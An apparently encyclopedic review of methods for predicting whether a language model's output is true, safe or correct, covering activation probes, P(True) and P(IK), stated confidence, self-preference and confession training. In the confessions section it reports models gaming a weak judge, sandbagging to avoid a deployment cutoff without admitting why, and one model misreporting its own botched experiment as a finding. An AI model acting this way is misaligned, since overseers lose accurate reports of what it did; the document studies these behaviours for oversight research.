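# Predicting whether a language model's output is true, safe or correct: hidden activations, self-evaluation and program checks

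## What do these classifiers predict, and what do they read?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. People use these models to answer questions, give advice and write software. Some of the output is false, some is harmful, and some of the code contains bugs that a quick reading will not catch. Since the early 2020s, researchers have worked on scoring a model's output to predict whether it is true, safe or correct. The easiest way is to ask the same model about its output. Another is to train a small classifier on the numbers the model computes while it processes the text. When the output is a program, a computer can also run it, or prove a theorem about it, to check whether it does what it should.

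### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The Google dialogue model in *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that a model looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, a feedforward step transforms the result, and the layer adds the output of both steps to the list it received. The resulting list is the token's hidden activation at that layer. The largest LaMDA model has 64 layers and lists of 8,192 numbers, so its hidden activations for a single token contain more than half a million numbers.

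After the last layer, the model multiplies the final list by a matrix, which gives one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The program draws the next token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

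When only two answer words matter, such as YES and NO, a researcher can get a graded judgement from a one-word answer by comparing the words' logits. The share of their combined probability that goes to YES is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin *m* is the YES logit minus the NO logit. A margin of 0 gives 50% and a margin of 2 gives 88%.

A token's activations depend only on the text up to that token, so those at the end of a question exist before the model starts its answer. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) trains classifiers on these activations to predict whether the answer will be right.

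A classifier is trained on labelled examples, such as a thousand answers each marked 1 for correct or 0 for wrong. A linear probe, the simplest classifier of activations, multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula above. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trains its probes. The researchers run each labelled text through the language model, store the activations from one middle layer, and adjust the probe until its scores fit the labels, leaving the language model unchanged. They minimise cross-entropy, which for each example is minus the logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the right label. This is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.3 when it is 0.1. The probe is then tested on examples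 that weren't used in training, preferably of a different kind.

This procedure is the same whatever the label means. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a critical review of the technique, lists as a limitation that the investigator has to choose the property in advance. The classifier learns to predict whatever the labels measure, and in this field labels with similar names measure rather different things.

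### Four things a label can record

When a classifier predicts whether a statement is true, the label comes from whoever compiled the dataset and looked up the fact. For example, "The US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%", from *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), is true whether or not a model has ever produced it. Azaria and Mitchell trained an early probe on curated statements of this sort in 2023.

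A separate target is whether a model's own answer is correct, for example when someone asks it for the poverty rate and it answers 9%. The label applies only to that model's answer, since another model may get the same question right. It usually comes from comparing the answer with a reference answer. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), an answer generally counts as correct if the reference appears in it before any wrong alternative. The classifier never sees the reference, as *LLM Microscope* (2025) makes explicit, since otherwise there would be nothing to predict. A probe can predict correct-or-wrong labels well from features of the answer alone, so *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) balances its labels to remove that shortcut.

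A variant predicts whether the model will answer a question correctly before it has produced an answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, call this probability P(IK), for "I know". They made the labels by sampling 30 answers to each question from the model and counting how many were correct. They also report an objection from the researcher Owain Evans. If a model is asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 and picks a number at random, it will be right about three times in four, which looks like partial knowledge.

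*Representation Engineering* (2023) defines a truthful model as one that avoids asserting falsehoods and an honest model as one that asserts what it thinks is true. A model that answers 9% to a neutral question and repeats 9% in a press release is wrong but honest. It is lying if it answers 11.4% to the neutral question but writes 4% in the press release because the prompt rewards a low figure.

To label such cases, Ren and colleagues infer what the model "believes" from its behaviour. They ask the question three times without pressure, add two indirect questions where the answer is yes or no, and record no belief if the replies conflict. A second language model then extracts the figure from each reply, and ordinary code compares the belief with the statement made under pressure. On 150 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, the automatic result matched 86.4% of the time, so roughly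 one label in seven is in doubt. The measure still captures something other than knowledge, since across 27 models accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cautions that honesty has no operational definition where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses to be true. Kadavath and colleagues use "honesty" as an umbrella term that includes truthfulness and calibration, so the word in a paper's title is weak evidence of what the paper measures.

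Safety has no reference answer to look up, so a person or a model has to judge each response against a written policy. Thoppilan and colleagues wrote safety objectives derived from Google's AI Principles and asked three crowdworkers to rate each LaMDA response against them. A response counted as safe if, for every objective, at least two of the three saw no violation. By 2026, language models do much of this rating. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) counts a response as unsafe when at least two of three safety models flag it. The models come from Meta, Google and Allen AI, and each has its own list of harms. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) uses a majority vote of language models, which agreed with human annotators about 94% of the time. Those judges are instructed to count refusals and incoherent text as safe. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein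 and colleagues, 2026) takes every training label from a language model that works through a fixed series of policy questions, and leaves a passage unlabelled when the possible outcomes disagree. A classifier trained on any of these labels learns to predict the verdict of a particular judge under a particular policy, and a response that passes can still be entirely false.

The four targets are hard to tell apart because they often agree. Correctness usually matches the model's judgement of its own answer, so a probe trained on correctness labels may have learned to predict either one. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) examines cases where the two conflict. For example, a model answers 197 to "What is 14 × 14?" and then, when asked whether that is correct, puts 86% on yes. In such cases, the probes often scored wrong answers that the model endorsed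 above right answers that it rejected. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and Lu kept only cases where the self-judgement was confident, so the size of the effect in larger models or less confident cases is unknown.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows the same problem with a game in which a model should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the expected answer are always identical, so no amount of data from those trials can show whether a probe reads the true bit or the expected answer.

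### Five ways to get a score

Li, Key and Ellis (2022) contrast these learned predictions with a different source of trust in *Toward Trustworthy Neural Program Synthesis*. (The first version, by Key, Li and Ellis (2022), was titled *I Speak, You Verify*.) Their paper is about systems that write code from English descriptions. They note that safety and alignment researchers train classifiers to predict whether language is truthful or safe, from hidden activations or by asking the model, and cite Thoppilan et al. and Kadavath et al. as examples.

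They see another option for programs, because a person or a model can write a specification, which they define as any property of the program that a machine can check. For a function that subtracts one list from another, a specification might require that [2, 3, 1] and [1, 1, 1] give [1, 2, 0], or that the output always have the same length as the inputs. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a piece of advice is harmful. They grant that a second network that ranks outputs improves performance, but they think it builds trust poorly, since "an inscrutable neural network cannot guarantee the correctness of another inscrutable network". They still call the two approaches complementary, and their own system feeds the results of program checks into a learned predictor.

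The learned methods differ in what they take as input and in how much retraining they need. Prompting needs none. For example, one detector in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false output, asks the model for its confidence between 0 and 1, extracts the number from the reply, and uses 0.5 if it finds none. Thoppilan and colleagues continued LaMDA's training on texts that end in a rating, such as the word UNSAFE followed by 0, and then used the probability of that final digit as the score. Kadavath and colleagues added a head to their model for P(IK), which is a new output that turns the activation at the last token into one number.

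| Method | What it reads | What training changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | The model's reply, or the probability of an answer word | Nothing | The confidence question in *OpenHalDet* |
| Fine-tuning the model to emit a rating | The probability of a rating token placed after the response | The language model | LaMDA's safety rating, by Thoppilan and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning with an added output head | A number computed from the last token's activation | The language model and the head | P(IK), by Kadavath and colleagues |
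| Probe on unchanged activations | Activations from one or more layers | The probe only | The question-only probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues |
| Running or proving a program | The program's behaviour on inputs, or its code as the subject of a proof | Nothing, but someone must supply a specification | The tests used by Li and colleagues |

Neither of the two works that Li and colleagues cite used a probe on unchanged activations. LaMDA outputs its rating as an ordinary token. P(IK) comes from an activation, but Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the entire model together with the head, so the activation is no longer the one that the original model would have computed. This difference matters because if a small probe succeeds on a frozen model, the information was already in the activations, in a form that a weighted sum or something close to it can extract. If a fine-tuned model succeeds,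 the fine-tuning may have put the information there. Even with a frozen model, a successful probe does not establish that the model uses what the probe finds, as Jayabahu states.

### One example for all the measures

Suppose a classifier scores four answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the answers with 0.9 and 0.7 are correct.

AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer scores above a random wrong one. Suppose two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.7, and two wrong ones score 0.8 and 0.6. The correct answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, all except 0.7 against 0.8, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If wrong answers count as the positive cases instead, the same scores give an AUROC of 0.25. A value far below 0.5 is therefore a strong signal with the sign reversed, which is how Jayabahu's ambiguity shows up. On the rival trials, the truth and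 the expected answer are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for one is always 1 minus its AUROC for the other.

When the correct and incorrect answers in a pair come from different questions, a classifier can rank many pairs correctly based on which question is harder, without detecting whether either answer is right. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) therefore also compares correct and incorrect answers to the same question, so that question difficulty is the same for both.

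A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often the answers are correct, so about 80% of the answers that receive a score of 80% should be correct. Four answers are too few to check this score by score, but the scores are too high on average, since their mean is 0.75 and only half the answers are correct. With more data, Kadavath and colleagues sort predictions into ten groups of equal size and average the gap between predicted and observed frequency, which gives the expected calibration error.

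The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Lower is better. Here the differences are 0.1, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6. Their squares add up to 1.10, so the Brier score is 0.275. A classifier that gives 0.5 whatever the answer gets 0.25, so the example classifier is worse by this measure, although it ranks answers better than chance.

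Subtracting 0.25 from every score corrects most of the miscalibration. The scores become 0.65, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.35, their mean equals the share of correct answers, and the Brier score drops to 0.2125. The AUROC is still 0.75, because the order of the answers hasn't changed. Ranking and calibration are separate properties, so a paper that reports only one of them doesn't establish the other.

To act on a score, someone has to set a threshold for accepting answers. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the classifier accepts. With the original scores, a threshold of 0.85 accepts one answer and gives 100% precision and 50% recall. A threshold of 0.65 accepts three answers and gives 67% precision and 100% recall. Raising the threshold does not always raise precision, since at 0.75 precision and recall are both 50%, which is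 worse than the result at either of the other thresholds. Li and colleagues count programming problems instead of answers. They define precision as the share of problems with a correct top-ranked program, among those for which the system offers any program.

Safety classifiers usually treat unsafe outputs as the positive class, so recall is the share of unsafe outputs they catch. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends heavily on how rare unsafe outputs are. If a classifier catches 90% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, about 95% of its flags are correct on a test set that is half unsafe. If only one output in a thousand is unsafe, it flags 90 unsafe outputs and 4,995 safe ones in every 100,000, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct. Its AUROC is the same in both cases. Kramár and colleagues account for this when they choose their threshold on separate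 validation data, giving the most weight to false alarms on harmless material.

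## Can a model tell whether its own answer is correct when asked?

Work on this question usually starts from the 2022 experiments of Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They tested language models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Nearly all their results come from models trained only to predict text and not tuned to act as assistants, and few people now use such models directly. A researcher can also ask a model whether its answer is safe.

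### P(True)

The first experiments used multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and the model had to reply with a letter. In this format, the probabilities that the largest model gave the letters were close to how often each option was right. The smaller models were less well calibrated. The letters matter because a model that writes out its answer may split its probability between two forms of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington".

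Calibration got worse when the last option was changed to "none of the above". Accuracy on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, also fell, because even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely. Including twenty worked examples in the prompt did not fix this. Apparently, a model can assign sensible probabilities to several options without being able to tell whether any one of them is right, which it must do to check its own answers.

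So Kadavath and colleagues asked about one proposed answer at a time. For a question about Australia, their prompt would look like this:

```
Question: What is the capital of Australia?
Proposed Answer: Sydney
Is the proposed answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

The researchers read the probabilities the model gives to "(A)" and "(B)" as the next piece of text, so the model doesn't have to write a reply. The probability of "(A)" is P(True). If "(A)" gets 0.2 and "(B)" gets 0.8, the model's estimated chance that Sydney is correct is 20%.

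When the proposed answers came from existing datasets, the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. For the model's own answers, P(True) was poorly calibrated without worked examples in the prompt and mostly stayed near 50%. Answers from a smaller model were easier for models of every size to judge. The researchers suggest that a model's own samples lie close to the boundary of what it treats as valid, or that it is overconfident about them. A model writes "Sydney" because that answer looks plausible to it, and the answer will probably look just as plausible when the model is asked to judge it.

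Twenty worked examples improved calibration a good deal but AUROC much less. Showing the model more of its own attempts helped further. The researchers sampled five answers to the same question, listed them in the prompt as brainstormed ideas, and then asked whether one of them was correct. In one example, the ideas for the third US president include Thomas Jefferson twice and three other names once each, and the model has to judge James Monroe. The repeated name suggests that Monroe is wrong. This method helped on trivia, arithmetic and other tasks with short answers, but less on programs and worked solutions to maths problems, perhaps because two long answers rarely match closely enough for repetition to be informative.

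With these improvements, answers with a P(True) above 50% were correct much more often than answers overall, and the difference grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues took this to suggest that checking improves faster than answering as models grow.

They also ran a short test on models tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which pushes a model towards replies that people rate highly. The tuned models looked badly overconfident. Dividing all their logits by 2.5 before the softmax, known as raising the temperature to 2.5, largely fixed this on three sets of questions. With two options, a logit margin of 5 gives the leading option a probability of 99.3%, and dividing by 2.5 lowers the margin to 2 and the probability to 88%. The division can't change which option is ahead, so it improves calibration without helping the model tell right from wrong. The researchers warned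 that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that no such adjustment could fix. Today's assistants have had far more of it than the models they tested.

### P(IK)

The model estimates P(True) from a question and a proposed answer, but P(IK) from the question alone. Kadavath and colleagues first tried asking the model to state P(IK) in its reply as a percentage, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, but dropped this when early experiments showed no major gain. They instead trained a classifier by fine-tuning the model with an added output head.

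The labels came from 30 sampled answers to each trivia question. If 20 were correct, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know", which is equivalent to a single soft label of 20/30. The cross-entropy loss for a predicted probability *p* of "I know" is −20 log *p* − 10 log(1 − *p*). This is smallest at *p* = 2/3, so the classifier does best by predicting the fraction of sampled answers that were correct.

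The researchers then compared a classifier trained on trivia alone with one trained on trivia, arithmetic, Python functions and LAMBADA, a task where the model supplies the last word of a passage. Neither classifier was trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In these figures, a question counts as known if more than half of the sampled answers were correct.

| Test material | AUROC, trained on trivia alone | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trivia alone | Brier score, four tasks |
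|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The classifier trained on trivia ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its probabilities for them were poor, with a Brier score more than four times that of the classifier whose training included arithmetic. It was mostly underconfident on new tasks. On LAMBADA it gave low scores to nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 50%. The classifier trained on four tasks, however, was overconfident on GSM8K. So a P(IK) classifier may still rank new kinds of questions usefully, but its percentages are unreliable and could be either too high or too low.

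A P(IK) classifier could also do well by learning which questions are hard for every model, without learning anything about its own model. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same design but different training text, using trivia questions that only one of the two got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the 650 questions that only A could answer and 0.408 on the 826 that only B could answer. Model B's averages were 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. Each classifier gave higher scores to the questions its own model could answer, but only by about six percentage points.

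In a second test, the researchers trained classifiers to predict one model's successes, starting from either that model or the other one. For predicting B's successes, starting from B gave an AUROC of 0.872 and starting from A gave 0.846. For predicting A's successes, both starting models gave 0.863. This also suggests that P(IK) mostly reflects difficulty that the two models share, with a small amount of self-knowledge.

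P(IK) also depends on what is in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put the relevant Wikipedia article before the question. They consider this generalisation encouraging because the training data contained only questions without added context. But the result doesn't show whether P(IK) measures more than a question's difficulty, because the article makes the question easier for any model.

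### How well do current models state their confidence?

Most commercial models do not expose their logits, so users now tend to ask the model to state its confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a prompt that includes the model's own earlier answer and ten labels to choose from, ranging from "No chance" for 0–10% to "Almost certain" for 90–100%. Other prompts ask for a number. In both cases, the model writes its confidence as text, which training can shape like any other text.

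The distinction between P(IK) and P(True) also applies to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *CALIBER* (2026) matches the confidence a model states before the working, which concerns whether it can solve the question, to its success rate over repeated attempts, much like the soft labels for P(IK). It matches the confidence stated after the working to whether that particular answer was right.

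Reasoning models are better at judging their own answers than models that answer straight away. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the correlation between stated confidence and the actual chance of being correct averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models from 2025 and 0.48 for the others. The others also gave rounder numbers, with 91% of their confidence figures being multiples of 5%, compared with 61% for the reasoning models. A high correlation means confidence rises with accuracy, but stated confidence can still be too high, and overconfidence grew as the questions got harder.

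ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. Some needed spatial reasoning and some exact arithmetic. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a Madrid kiosk on a given day. A model that guesses among four options and honestly states 25% gets a Brier score of 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. Five of the 15 did worse than honest guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last at 0.367. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low reasoning setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the high one, so some reasoning helped and more made no clear difference.

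A human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the best models can match or exceed the human baseline, but this is a bit generous to the models because the Brier score also rewards being right more often. If each had stated their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which was right 82.7% of the time, would have scored 0.143, and the volunteer, who was right 70.5% of the time, would have scored 0.208. Compared with those figures, the volunteer's actual confidence ratings lowered the score by half and Gemini's by a little over a quarter. There was only one volunteer, but they seem to have been much better than Gemini at knowing which answers to doubt.

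Newer models can still be overconfident. In a test of question answering by AI agents, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. Almost all its confidence figures were between 90% and 100%, so a user who accepted only answers in that range would accept nearly all of them, and almost one in five would be wrong. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave a wider range of confidence figures. It was close to calibrated in the ordinary condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

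Training can help, for example by rewarding a model for stating high confidence when it is right and low confidence when it is wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does some of the time, so it works poorly on a model that nearly always states a similar high confidence and rarely gives a low one to reward. The paper proposes first using ordinary training, with confidence targets computed from the model's own repeated attempts, so that the model already uses the whole scale when reinforcement learning begins. This improved both calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers across 16 benchmarks.

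After the calibration training in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), the model still gave wrong answers, but most of them came with low confidence, so a user could see which answers to check. The paper interprets this as evidence that the original model already held the relevant signal and that training made the model better at putting it into words.

### What does stated confidence track?

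A model might state high confidence because its answer is probably right, or because it is inclined to stand by the answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, separates these two explanations with an experiment adapted from research on rodents. The model first answers a question and rates its confidence. It learns only afterwards that it can either give this answer to a user or withdraw it and say "I don't know". Kumaran measured how well the confidence rating predicted whether the model gave the answer, and how well it predicted whether the answer was correct.

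The comparison signal was the temperature-adjusted probability of the chosen option letter, close to what Kadavath and colleagues used for multiple-choice questions. In four models that answered without reasoning first, this letter probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80 on two sets of questions. Stated confidence reached only 0.51 to 0.68, but it was better at predicting the decision. With labels such as "Likely", its AUROC was higher for the decision than for correctness in all eight combinations of model and question set, with a median difference of 0.13. For the letter probability, the median difference was 0.02.

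Confidence could predict withdrawal very well even if it were only a noisy estimate of correctness, because the model might withdraw every answer whose confidence falls below a threshold. To test this, Kumaran removed from stated confidence everything that the letter probability could account for. If confidence were only a noisy estimate, the remainder should be noise and predict nothing. It still predicted whether the model withdrew its answer (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

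The test assumes that the letter probability captures most of the information the model has to go on, which is reasonable for these models but hard to confirm. The result also allows a more charitable reading than the title suggests. The model's stated confidence and its decisions could both reflect a real but mistaken estimate of which answers are correct, in which case both would be wrong together. This reading predicts much the same data as the reading that stated confidence measures readiness to commit, and the difference matters little to someone who wants to know whether the answer is right.

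The pattern held in four reasoning models, where stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations. Letter probability is a weaker standard for these models because they have often settled on an answer long before they write the letter. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than letter probability did in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compute both. In one model, Gemma 4, the activations just after an answer predicted the later decision much better than they predicted correctness. Shifting those activations along a direction linked to stated confidence changed how often the model withdrew its answers.

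These experiments measure confidence before the user replies. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tracked four signals through a conversation: stated confidence, the average probability of the answer's tokens, a probe on hidden activations, and P(True). The user either asked again, agreed, or said the model was wrong and gave another answer, which was sometimes correct. The fullest results are for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model.

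The four signals moved in different directions on the same messages. Stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when accuracy stayed flat or improved. The probability of the answer's tokens often rose. P(True) hardly changed when the user asked again or agreed. When the user pushed a wrong answer, P(True) fell by 0.26 on average, and by 0.85 on questions where the model had been right but gave in. After one further message from the user, calibration error had fallen for stated confidence, risen for token probability and stayed the same for P(True). The probe's output rose both for errors the model kept and for errors it corrected, although on held-out questions this appeared only in Qwen2.5-7B. Tran concludes that the signals cannot all be estimates of a single underlying confidence, so the "confidence" figures in two studies may not be comparable.

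Asking again was also a poor way to find errors. Of 81 trivia answers that were still wrong after the question was repeated once, further repeats corrected two and a fresh chat corrected none. When offered a way to abstain, the model did so on 94% of these questions, but also on 62% of the questions it had been getting right. Supplying the correct answer fixed between 75% and 95% of the errors, but this requires already knowing the answer.

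### Preference for its own work

Self-evaluation often means choosing between two pieces of work, one of them the model's own. An earlier study, *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, found that models preferred their own text to text by other models or by people. A reader's comment on the study suggests that a model judges an answer by, in effect, answering the question again and comparing the two answers. Two runs of the same model agree more often than runs of two different models, so the model approves its own answer more often, whether or not it is right. This explanation doesn't require vanity, and it would also apply to a person marking their own exam. It may also partly explain why the models Kadavath and colleagues studied had so much trouble judging their own samples.

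Jinming Yang and colleagues compared 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce the bias and could make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

A model can also misjudge its own work when it has nothing to compare that work with. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the other models' abilities. Its output did not mark the claim as doubtful, and someone had to look at the set-up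 to notice the mistake.

### Training models to report their own failures

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report its failures. After its answer, the model writes a second output, called a confession, that lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

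On tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI's wording suggests that this is a share of all responses, not just of those in which the model broke an instruction. If the model broke an instruction in half of its responses, it failed to confess in nearly 9% of those, and the share would be higher if it broke instructions less often.

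Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, expect training to favor honest confessions over convincing false ones, even though the scoring model has no record of what really happened and can be fooled. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that an honest attempt passes the tests 10% of the time, while a trick fools the grader 50% of the time. The trick then has the higher expected reward. In the confession, a lie might again succeed 50% of the time, but honesty is now easy because the model only has to point to the trick. As long as the scoring model accepts true admissions more than half the time, the model can expect more reward for confessing honestly.

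OpenAI tested this by deliberately training with a weak judge. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. During training, the judge's verdicts on the letters became less accurate. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its violations.

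A later comparison by Barak and colleagues found that training mattered mainly when the model had misbehaved. After training, the model was more likely to name the instruction it had broken instead of saying it was unsure. The exception was a test of sandbagging, which means performing badly on purpose. In that test, the model often admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay under a score that would have stopped its deployment. Barak and colleagues also note that a model may answer honestly about what it is asked but omit other problems.

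A critic commenting on *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* disputes the argument about rewards. The critic says an admission is easy to check because the judge knows where to look, but checking a confession that everything is fine is as hard as checking the original answer. The critic accepts that confession training can work while models are bad at predicting which lies they will get away with, but doesn't expect this to last.

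OpenAI reports that almost all of the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not recognise its mistake. This limits the use of confessions for predicting correctness, because they can reveal a shortcut the model took but not an error it fails to recognise, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia.

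## How is truthfulness read from hidden activations?

A probe uses a model's activations to predict whether a statement is true, rather than the confidence ratings or confessions the model writes. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) expected this to work because representing which sentences are false can help a model predict the next words. A correction often follows a false sentence such as "The sun orbits the Earth", but rarely follows a true one.

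### Choosing the statements

Azaria and Mitchell turned rows from tables of facts about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals and companies into true sentences, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". They made false sentences by using a value from another row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". ChatGPT wrote a sixth set, of scientific facts and their opposites, and two people checked it. The six sets contained 6,084 sentences in total.

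True sentences are often more probable as text than false ones, so a probe trained on such data might learn to detect probable text instead of truth. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used negation to separate the two. After "The city of Paris is not in", Meta's LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although it would make the sentence false. For statements of this form, truth and probability had a correlation of −0.63, compared with +0.85 for the same statements without "not". They also trained probes to tell probable text from improbable text. On datasets where truth and probability are negatively correlated, these probes did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones.

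Researchers can also use the model's own answers, marked right or wrong. These are closer to what a deployed probe would have to judge, but they are harder to label correctly. Azaria and Mitchell had a model write 245 sentences, and the three judges who labeled them all marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, although it is true in winter. The probe, trained on the curated sentences, called about 70% of the new ones true, while the judges marked only 48.6% true. With a threshold of 0.5, the best version of the probe was 64% accurate. Using 30% of the sentences to choose a new threshold gave 71% accuracy on the rest, with an average threshold of 0.88.

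### Choosing a layer and a token

Azaria and Mitchell expected the early layers to process mainly low-level features of the text and the last layer to process mainly information about the next token. They compared five layers in each of two 32-layer models. The 20th layer was best in OPT-6.7b, with 71% accuracy compared with 64% for the last layer. The 16th was best in LLaMA-2-7b, with 83% compared with 71% for the last layer.

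The best layer depends on the model, so researchers usually choose it using validation data, but a rough choice may be good enough. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) tested probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.952 at the best layer, 0.941 at the middle layer and 0.918 at the last. Averaging the predictions from five good layers gave 0.954.

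The choice of token can matter more. In the answer "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", correctness depends on "Hartford". In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad and colleagues use the term "exact answer" for the tokens that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct. A second language model finds them in each response. The table gives the AUROC of linear probes on Mistral-7b-instruct. The pronoun task uses sentences where a pronoun could refer to either of two people.

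| Where the probe reads | Trivia | Pronouns | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The gain was smaller for trivia on Llama 3 8B, where the exact answer gave 0.83 and the last token 0.81. Finding the exact answer can also go wrong. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) avoids this step by learning which token to use while training the detector.

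A probe at the end of the question can flag a likely error before the model writes anything. But it gives every answer to that question the same score, so it can't tell right answers from wrong ones. A compromise is to probe the activations early in the model's reasoning. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, did this with 1,500 competition maths problems. After four tokens of reasoning, a linear probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.84 whether the final answer would be correct.

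Problem difficulty probably explains some of that, since the AUROC was 0.77 within the easy problems and 0.72 within the hard ones. David also limited every solution to 512 tokens, and 566 reached that limit, so the probe may have partly learned to predict which problems need a long solution.

For ready-made statements, Marks and Tegmark chose which token to probe by experiment. They ran a model on "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and stored all its activations. Then they ran it on the false sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada", replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding stored one, and checked whether the model became more likely to label the sentence true. Replacements had an effect at the city's name, at the end of the statement (including the full stop), and at the end of the prompt, just before the model's verdict. Marks and Tegmark trained their probes on activations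 at the full stop, because it comes after the whole statement but before the verdict.

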